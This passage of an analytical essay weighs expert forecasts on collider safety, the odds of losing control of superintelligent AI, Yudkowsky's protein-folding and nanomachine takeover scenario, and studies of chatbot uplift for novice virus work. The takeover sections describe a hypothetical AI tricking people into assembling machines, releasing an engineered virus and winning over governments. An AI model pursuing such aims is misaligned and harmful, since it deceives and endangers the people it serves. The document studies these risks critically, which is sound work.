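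Brookhaven's record gives some grounds for concern. Kent understood that the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original safety assessment, and knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek approval again after the assessment was revised. According to Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the revised assessment acknowledges that all the astronomical bounds could fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed another gap. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

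None of these corrections revealed a real danger, and nearly all came from people who understood the physics. Insiders' vested interest is therefore a better reason to demand independent physicists than to trust non-physicists. Protesters have motives too, and Ord and colleagues warn that people who want to find danger are as prone to bias as people who want to find safety. They recommend a separate "red team" whose job is to attack the assessment. When R. Plaga argued in 2008 that black holes from colliders might be dangerous, the physicists Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008).

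### A Compton calculation for AI

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people at every mental task. Engels, Tegmark and colleagues named this probability the Compton constant. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in simple games, and proposed that more realistic tests could provide an estimate. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark said "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and put the probability at 90 percent.

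The name is unfortunate, since Compton's number probably didn't come from a calculation. A deeper objection is that Bethe could rely on laws that physicists had tested at higher energies than a bomb would produce in air, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, or has been able to test one. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and that experts disagree widely about the probability.

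*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this difference is one of degree. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the fatal 1986 launch. When people can't avoid a decision, they have to use experts' rough judgments. This is a good reason to take warnings seriously, but it doesn't make a rough judgment as reliable as a calculation from tested laws.

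The formula shows that a calculation could settle little for now. Suppose a company calculated a one in a million chance of losing control, but there was an even chance that its argument was flawed. If you would otherwise have put the risk at 10 percent, your estimate should fall to about 5 percent, and almost all of that still comes from your original judgment. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, gave such a judgment in September 2026, when he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A warning from inside a company deserves attention because it seems to go against the company's interest, though Axios notes that some people dismissed this one as marketing.

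## Protein folding and self-replicating nanomachines

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction often have to explain how a computer program could kill anyone. For years Yudkowsky usually answered with a scenario about chemistry, which he set out in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In it, an AI system that thinks a million times faster than a person works out how proteins fold, which lets it design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds better ones, until the AI has machines that copy themselves and rearrange matter at the molecular scale. Yudkowsky guessed that this might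 take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding.

*AGI Ruin* (2022) changed the final product to "diamondoid bacteria", which would live on sunlight and air, drift around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, because a superintelligence would presumably think of something better. In 2008, he had warned that every added detail makes a story less likely to be true.

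The story depends on AI solving protein folding and then building machines that outdo living cells. People doubted both steps. Within 12 years of the chapter, an AI system far short of superintelligence predicted how proteins fold, but nobody has come close to building the machines.

### Why folding looked hard

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, made from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, often in less than a second, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In experiments that began in the 1950s, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme and found that it folded back up in a test tube. The sequence of amino acids therefore seemed to contain all the information needed to predict the shape. But nobody could reliably predict it, and measuring a single shape in the laboratory could take years.

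Trying every possible shape of a protein would take far too long, as the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969. If each of 100 amino acids can take just three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Testing ten trillion of them a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Since real proteins fold quickly, he reasoned that something must guide them to the right shape.

Ron Unger and John Moult made a more formal argument in 1993. They modelled a protein as a chain of beads on a grid and proved that finding the lowest-energy arrangement is NP-hard. If the usual assumptions of computer science are right, any method that solves every case needs time that grows explosively as the chain gets longer. Yudkowsky recalls that when he predicted a superintelligence would solve protein folding, some people asked how he knew it was solvable at all.

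The proof is sound, but it concerns the worst cases. It shows that any fast method must fail on some sequences, which need not be the ones found in living things. The LessWrong post *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* explains why natural sequences differ so much from the worst cases. Evolution has kept a tiny and unusual selection of all possible sequences, which fold reliably into a few thousand families of shapes. A chain that got stuck halfway through folding would have been useless to the cell, so natural selection removed most of the hard cases.

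The post nevertheless criticises Yudkowsky for arguing that folding must be tractable because evolution kept finding proteins that fold. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to search with, so its success doesn't show that a computer could learn the pattern in a reasonable time. That seems right. Yudkowsky's argument was a good reason to think the problem might be solvable, but it didn't show how much data or time a solution would take. The post also says that nobody has solved the actual problem, because a program trained on natural proteins will fail on arbitrary sequences. This matters less for the nanomachine story than it seems to, since an AI designing proteins could choose sequences that fold predictably.

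### The contest that settled it

A year later, Moult helped to found a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), so he evidently did not think the proof made prediction hopeless. CASP takes place every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit their predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measurements.

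The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors line up the predicted and measured shapes, calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. Moult regarded a prediction scoring about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

For years, the best teams scored about 40 or less on the hardest proteins. In 2018, AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, scored nearly 60 on them. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins in the 2020 contest and 87 on the hardest group.

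Nobody seems to have polled specialists beforehand, but the solution came much sooner than many of them expected. Moult said he had never thought he would see it in his lifetime. Still, people who spend their careers on a problem and hold a contest in it every two years presumably think it can be solved. An outsider who deferred to them would have correctly believed that a solution was possible but expected it too late. The sceptics who cited the hardness proof were mistaken about something the specialists had already taken into account.

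Experts conceded within days because the contest left them little to dispute. DeepMind could not have picked easy proteins or fitted its program to the answers, and the field had used the score for years. The biologist Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had spent about a decade trying to work out the shape of one protein from X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, his team did it in half an hour. The day after the announcement, The NESS's *AI Mostly Solves Protein Folding* (2020), a post on a sceptics' society's blog, treated the matter as largely settled. In 2024, two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

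AlphaFold 2 usually needs the sequences of related proteins from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together across species are probably close together in the folded shape. The program predicts the final shape but not how the chain folds into it, and it does poorly on proteins that have no fixed shape or switch between several.

The nanomachine scenario also requires the reverse of what AlphaFold 2 does. A builder has to start with a job and find a protein that will do it in a beaker full of other molecules. When another forum user raised AlphaFold 2's limits, Yudkowsky agreed that it hadn't solved this harder problem, and said this was why nobody can yet build general machines out of proteins. But the first step of his 2008 scenario required this ability. AlphaFold 2 therefore vindicated him against people who thought folding itself was intractable, but completed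 only part of that step. Baker and others have since designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and some simple enzymes. A set of proteins that assembles itself into a programmable factory would be far more complicated.

### Drexler's assemblers

The idea of such a factory comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. According to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by holding molecules in exact positions so that they react only where they should. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* he called these machines assemblers and said they would be able to bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern." His technical book *Nanosystems* followed in 1992.

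In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they happen to collide in the right way. In mechanosynthesis, the method Drexler proposed, a tool would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists some of the performance figures he calculated. Each device would position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre and perform more than a million operations a second. A production system could double its own capacity in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become a million tonnes after 30 doublings, in about three and a half days, if it never ran short of materials or energy.

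Drexler told GiveWell that "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popular description, and that his more recent proposal did not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object. He now proposed desktop factories, fixed in place and fed with simple molecules. He said that "grey goo", in which free-roaming machines consume the world, could not arise by accident because somebody would have to design the machines deliberately.

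### Smalley's fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need to control every atom near the one it was placing, because they all affect the reaction. This would require many tiny fingers, which would not all fit in the space because they would also be made of atoms. He added that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off. These became known as the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

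Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and ordinary chemical forces would make them react. Ribosomes in cells already do something similar when they make proteins by holding amino acids in place and joining them one at a time.

Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now granted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said it would have to work in water and so could never make steel, silicon chips or most of what Drexler promised. Drexler answered that his factories would be dry, with conveyors and positioning arms in place of drifting molecules, and that his calculations allowed for this. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children." According to *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society, the two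 seemed to be talking past each other.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. But Smalley's question about what could replace water and enzymes was a good one, and answering it fully required chemistry experiments as well as calculations.

### What the 2006 review could and could not judge

An official study might have settled how seriously to take Drexler. A 2003 bill in the US Congress called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but The New Atlantis reports that the final version required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Everyone already knew that molecules could arrange themselves, as they do when water freezes. An official of a nanotechnology trade group had admitted to approaching a senator's staff to have the original study removed.

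The committee considered the wider question anyway in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in the National Research Council's review of the government's nanotechnology programme. According to the chapter, self-assembly can produce materials and simple devices but can't correct mistakes. If each part has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong, a device with 1,000 parts comes out perfect about 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 parts, that falls to about one time in 22,000. Complicated machines therefore need additional mechanisms, such as a way to remove faulty components, and cells have several of these.

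The National Research Council committee reached no verdict on Drexler's factories. It found that his arguments used accepted science, and it identified no fatal error in them. But hardly anyone had tested the key ideas, and people can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it. The committee said the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems could not be "reliably predicted at this time." It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right, but rockets did not reach orbit until 1957.

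Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive. It had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature and no interest in them from mainstream scientists. GiveWell found that only two pages of the Society's report dealt with the subject, and that they relied on the exchange with Smalley, one paper that Drexler co-wrote, and one chemist's opinion. This is weak support for a consensus. The American committee had at least considered the arguments and concluded that nobody could know yet. Neither body asked what would change if a superintelligence did the research.

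### Placing two carbon atoms

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to develop mechanosynthesis with diamond, which they chose for its stiffness. They hoped to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. In 2023 a computational physicist saw Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and investigated what had happened to the project, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum. Only Yudkowsky and people quoting him appeared to have used the phrase.

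Nearly all the project's publications were theoretical. The physicist looked closely at one that simulated a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface, the most basic operation a diamond factory would need. The tool held the pair with two germanium atoms at its tip. Lowering it onto the surface was easy because the carbon bonded to the diamond, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy, a typical amount for a chemical bond. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But it took less energy for the carbon pair to come away with the tool than to stay behind, which the physicist compared to laying bricks with gloves covered in superglue.

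In the simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five to leave the pair behind, and a silicon version failed every time. With a success rate of one in five, the chance of placing ten pairs in a row is about one in ten million. Two tools could also fuse if their tips touched, and a tool could pick up stray hydrogen and become useless. A later, more detailed simulation found that the germanium tool worked every time. The physicist thought this was odd because the system would have to end up in the less favourable state every time, but didn't claim the expertise to reject it.

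Only an experiment could show which simulation was right, and the project had one experimental team. It was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had published a detailed critique of such schemes in 2004 and then agreed to test one. His team started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurred images of its surface with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with an extremely sharp tip. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether a tool had placed an atom.

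The main difficulty was the routine task of repairing the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back, which is slow. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and had more success, including a tiny switch that they flipped by mechanical force. The diamond project faded out in the early 2010s without anyone placing a single pair of carbon atoms.

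Moriarty told the physicist that science was a "long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers first used a microscope to spell out letters with single atoms around 1990, but 33 years later nobody had used one to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. The physicist guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had expected the technology much sooner. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky made one of several confident early forecasts, predicting that it would arrive by 2010.

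### Stronger than flesh

Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the old word made people worry about how to build diamond. A covalent bond is a strong bond in which atoms share electrons. He had often said that weak forces like static cling hold proteins together, and that machines held together by covalent bonds instead would be much tougher than living things.

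The physicist objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. These bonds join each amino acid in a protein to the next, while the folded chain keeps its shape mainly through weaker forces. The phrase "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" would make anyone who knows a little chemistry stop listening.

Yudkowsky withdrew one of his statements but defended the general idea. He wrote that a structure of steel beams joined with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. He also argued that evolution hasn't led to anything better because natural selection works through small changes that must each be useful immediately, so it rarely produces designs that need several new parts together. For example, a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, and Yudkowsky knew of only three cases in which a freely rotating wheel had evolved.

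A protein engineer in the discussion thought the static-cling picture was factually wrong but captured something real about how proteins behave. A chemist who contacted the physicist after reading the criticism was less impressed. Many weak bonds acting together can be stronger than a single covalent strand, which is part of why collagen and Kevlar are strong. Cells can also break a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, whereas a broken diamond part would be very hard to take apart. On wheels, the blog post *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* replies that rotating parts occur in several other places, including enzymes that unwind DNA. They are uncommon because a part that bends back and forth is usually smaller and works just as well.

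Yudkowsky is right that evolution misses designs an engineer could find. But a lack of strength didn't stop the diamond project, and strong bonds caused its superglue problem. Enzymes work by gripping molecules weakly enough to release them. To show that a tougher machine could replace a bacterium, Yudkowsky would have to explain how it could both resist damage and do the bacterium's chemistry.

### Impossible, not by this route, or not soon

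Critics of nanomachines make several claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly. The boldest is that such machines are physically impossible. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a LessWrong post by someone who admits to knowing little physics, argues that this would be hard to prove because a proof would have to rule out every one of the many conceivable designs. In practice, that would mean showing that existing life is close to the best possible.

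One blogger with a good knowledge of chemistry argues that a self-replicating nanomachine would end up being much like a living cell. To copy itself, the machine must carry out many selective reactions, which takes flexible molecules much like enzymes. Those molecules need water, which would ruin the vacuum that diamond tools require. Once a designer has added enzymes, water and a supply of parts, the machine is a cell with robot arms that serve no purpose. This is a strong argument against bacteria-like diamond machines that live in the open air. It works less well against a sealed factory, which could use pumps, refrigeration and purified ingredients that no bacterium has.

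Random jostling by heat also raises the energy that molecular machines need, but doesn't rule them out. The chance that heat drives a molecular ratchet backwards falls exponentially with the energy used on each step. If a step uses 20 times the typical thermal energy, the chance is about e⁻²⁰, or one in 500 million. A device doing a million steps a second would slip about every eight minutes. With twice the energy per step, it would slip less than once every 7,000 years. But a forum user who had done a doctorate with this kind of microscope warned that stray atoms and unpredictable clumping would remain, and compared the machine to a robot made of jelly trying to shuffle cards.

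The people GiveWell interviewed, including Moriarty, mostly found it plausible that some form of Drexler's technology was feasible in principle, so an outsider who defers to specialists should not call it impossible. But the size of the design space is no evidence that any particular design works, since most conceivable machines don't. Living cells prove that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but they don't prove that far better ones can.

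A narrower claim is that nobody will build self-replicating nanomachines by placing carbon atoms on diamond. The evidence for this is fairly good, though one small, poorly funded project can't rule out the method permanently. The physicist and a critic who took AI risk very seriously disagreed much less about physics than the tone of such debates suggests. In the discussion of the 2023 investigation, the critic gave diamond-based factories only about a 5 percent chance of ever appearing, compared with roughly 50 percent for some very powerful nanofactory. The physicist put the chance that a diamond factory could work at between 0 and 10 percent, but was more than 95 percent sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible.

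They disagreed mainly about how long it would take. The critic thought that a million superintelligent systems, with a country's worth of people to do physical work for them, might do in a few years what would take humanity many decades. The physicist answered that experiments cause most of the delay. Accurate simulations of molecules take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and still rely on approximations. Researchers have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. The critic replied that the same reasoning in 1600 would have put flying machines thousands of years away.

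Here the specialists can answer only part of the question. Moriarty knows better than almost anyone what has to go right in the laboratory, but his "long way" describes research by people. How much AI could speed up that research depends on how much of the work is thinking. Protein folding suited AI because laboratories had spent decades measuring and publishing about 170,000 protein shapes, which gave DeepMind's program plenty to learn from. No comparable data exists for mechanosynthesis, so an AI would have to collect it first or work without it.

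This makes Yudkowsky's one-week timeline look very doubtful. In 2008 the fastest companies he mentioned took 72 hours to return an order, which leaves time for two rounds of experiments. Moriarty's team needed ten months to find out that they could barely see the surface they wanted to work on. The AI would get thousands of years of thinking time in that week, and once it had a working machine in the beaker it could run further tests much faster. But its first machine would have to be designed from untested theory and work almost immediately. Outsiders should defer to the experimenters on how often such designs do. Whether the AI could succeed in a few years or decades is a much more open question, and no field has the expertise to settle it.

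### Does the argument for AI risk need nanomachines?

Yudkowsky now relies on them less. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that people can expect to lose to a much smarter opponent even if they can't predict its moves, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program. The book's main takeover story depends on an engineered virus and on robots that replace human workers, with advanced molecular machines appearing only late. One reader, replying to *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, welcomed the book's move away from exotic nanotechnology as the main threat.

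The general argument survives without Drexler. An AI system that wanted to do without people would need some way to keep itself running, and the same post suggests that modified organisms or ordinary robot factories would be enough. But these alternatives could differ enormously in speed. If nothing runs short, a billionfold expansion takes 30 doublings:

| What is copying itself | Time to double | Time to grow a billionfold |
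|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in rich food | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Drexler's factory, as calculated | under 3 hours | under 4 days |
| Small animals, if an AI could adapt them as tools | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 3 months |
| Robot factories, on an optimistic estimate | 5 weeks | 3 years |
| A machine shop, not counting electronics and other parts it cannot make | about 5 years | 150 years |

The last two estimates are rough guesses from people in the LessWrong discussion. The person who made the machine-shop estimate also pointed out that real workshops depend on the whole world economy for materials, so a self-sufficient factory would probably come after a long period in which machines make most but not all of their own parts.

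Dropping nanomachines from the argument weakens the claim that a takeover would be sudden and invisible, because people can see mines, power stations and robots, and have years to react. The reader who welcomed the change of emphasis in Yudkowsky's book thought that an AI limited to robot factories might leave humanity two or three chances to correct its mistakes, though the AI might also use the time to win over governments and investors. An engineered virus could still kill quickly, but an AI that released one before it had robots would lose the people who keep its computers running.

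## Biologists' forecasts of what AI would do for novices in the laboratory

A person could make an engineered virus with a chatbot's help, even without an AI takeover. Few people know how to build a virus, and hardly any of them want to cause mass death. AI safety researchers warned that a good enough chatbot could give the skill to people who have the motive. How serious this risk is depends on uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves what a person can do.

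Many biologists replied that amateurs fail for lack of practical skill, not information. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down and mostly learn by doing the work. For example, reading does not teach someone to tell by eye whether their cells are healthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes the same point, that untrained people often lack skill rather than knowledge.

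Some laboratory scientists think this argument is too comforting. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological disasters. They point out that tacit knowledge covers very different things, from muscle memory to judgment that an expert could write down but hasn't. A beginner can learn to handle liquids accurately in days or weeks, but diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think critics make the barrier look higher than it is by grouping the easy skills with the hard ones. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic laboratory skills can't be very rare.

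The number of degrees shows that many people can learn these skills from teachers, but not that someone can learn them alone. But scholars developed the tacit-knowledge argument by studying weapons programmes, before anyone could photograph a failed experiment and ask a chatbot what had gone wrong. Researchers therefore had to test whether the argument held for advanced AI.

### A test that experts expected to last until the 2030s

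Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They first asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years at a constant rate. The researchers then asked for conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a stated event occurred or AI reached a stated level of capability.

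One condition concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone who guessed would be right at best about once in 16 tries. Virologists who could search the internet averaged only 22 percent, even on questions in their own specialties. The median expert thought that if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test, the risk would rise to 1.5 percent a year, or one epidemic every 67 years.

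Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. But when the researchers checked with SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The model scored 44 percent on the test and beat 94 percent of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties.

This was only partly a failure of biological expertise, since knowing virology does not help much in predicting how fast AI will improve. The superforecasters also underestimated the pace of AI progress, as many forecasters had done for AI benchmarks in a 2022 tournament. The experts were better placed to make the conditional forecasts, which took the AI capability as given.

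Even the experts' forecasts are hard to take at face value. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the experts also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median forecast for that scenario was 1.25 percent, slightly lower than for one in which AI did well on a written test. The difference is too small to mean much, but the influenza scenario sounds far more dangerous. The experts seem to have assumed that an AI system with a top score on the test would also greatly help non-experts in the laboratory.

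A later survey also suggests that the 1.5 percent figure was not a settled judgment. The institute surveyed a different group after o3 had passed the threshold, and that group's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, although the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Taken literally, the first study implied a figure about five times higher. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, since the two groups were different.

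### The Active Site trial

To find out whether a high score on a written test meant much in the laboratory, researchers had to watch novices at work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, did this in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI, or the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters that block dangerous questions turned off.

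Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks resembling the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a safe virus that cannot copy itself unaided. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

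Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
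| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial had too few successes to give a precise estimate of AI's effect on the main measure. The group with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as the group without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

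The secondary results look better for AI. The group with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in that group reached the step. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. AI most likely helped modestly, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

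The trial could mislead in either direction about a real attacker. Half the participants were studying biology or a related science, and all of them had equipment and materials that an attacker would need to obtain. But a determined person could spend far more than 156 hours and could ask people for help, which the trial did not allow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, paid for part of the study and had an interest in a reassuring answer. Registering the main measure in advance and keeping the judges blind are good protections against bias from that interest.

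### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
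| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to measure uplift well, but it was large enough to show that most of these predictions were too high. If 16 percent of novices with AI could do the tasks, a group of 77 should have produced about 12 successes, and would have produced four or fewer only about once in 280 trials. The virologists' forecast implied about 31 successes. For novices without AI, the superforecasters' forecast of 8 percent was very close, while the virologists' 30 percent was more than four times the actual rate.

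The ranking of the forecasters is less certain. There were only 17 virologists, they disagreed among themselves, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for novices with AI (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues resampled their data many times, the superforecasters gave the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in just over 75 percent of the resamples. They also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the best 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If the groups had been equally good, the chance of finding no virologists among the 15 would have been less than 2 percent, though the choice of 15 was arbitrary. The virologists probably did worse, but one trial is weak evidence for a general claim about virologists.

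The virologists' large error was about how well beginners would do with or without a chatbot. They were more accurate about how much AI would help. Their two medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 than the superforecasters' 2 or the whole group's 2.25, though dividing one median by another is a crude measure.

The surveyed virologists' prediction of 30 percent is surprising because the tacit-knowledge argument came from biology. Anyone who took that argument seriously should have expected very few novices to get through eight weeks of unsupervised laboratory work. Perhaps the virologists had never accepted it, or thought it applied only to harder procedures. People who have done a task for years may also forget how hard it was to learn. Virologists rarely watch untrained strangers work alone, so they lacked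 the practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. The trial's designers made a similar mistake, planning for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it.

Specialists underestimated how well AI would do on written questions and overestimated how well novices would do at the bench. Someone deciding whether to defer may find that an argument circulating in a field and its members' survey forecasts lead to different predictions. In this case the argument was more accurate. Someone who accepted it and ignored the virologists' percentages would have expected most novices to fail even with a very knowledgeable chatbot, and 95 percent of them failed.

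Parry and colleagues showed the results to the forecasters three months later, and 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change seems right given how imprecise the trial was, especially since many other things determine whether anyone causes an epidemic.

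### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The tacit-knowledge argument was right that novices would fail, but less accurate about why. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because mentors traditionally teach sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells. More than half of the novices succeeded at it without AI. In each group, more than 80 percent failed to assemble DNA, although much of that task is planning, which people do on a computer.

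In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had a plan for assembling DNA that could have worked in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people chose the right materials and only 12 then succeeded, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones.

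If all 60 people who started the task had been given a sound plan and had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, raising the group's success rate from 16 percent to 32. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised a good plan were likely to be more careful in the laboratory too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. They work at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and SecureBio had just published its case against the tacit-knowledge barrier. But the notebooks are good evidence that the chatbots' mistakes deprived some participants of a chance to succeed.

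Participants with AI rated it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because videos can show hand technique. Forty percent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it. But those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this, so telling novices to use it more might not have changed much.

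### The same models at a desk

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI group also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Participants used largely the same generation of models as those in Active Site's trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the contrast between the two studies comes mainly from the kind of work rather than from better AI.

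The exact figure calls for caution. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them answered nearly all the shorter questions. Novices with AI also often scored lower than the AI did alone, so the study partly measured how much of the AI's answer made it into the novice's answer. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result. The odds of writing a workable plan for recreating a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for non-experts with only the internet.

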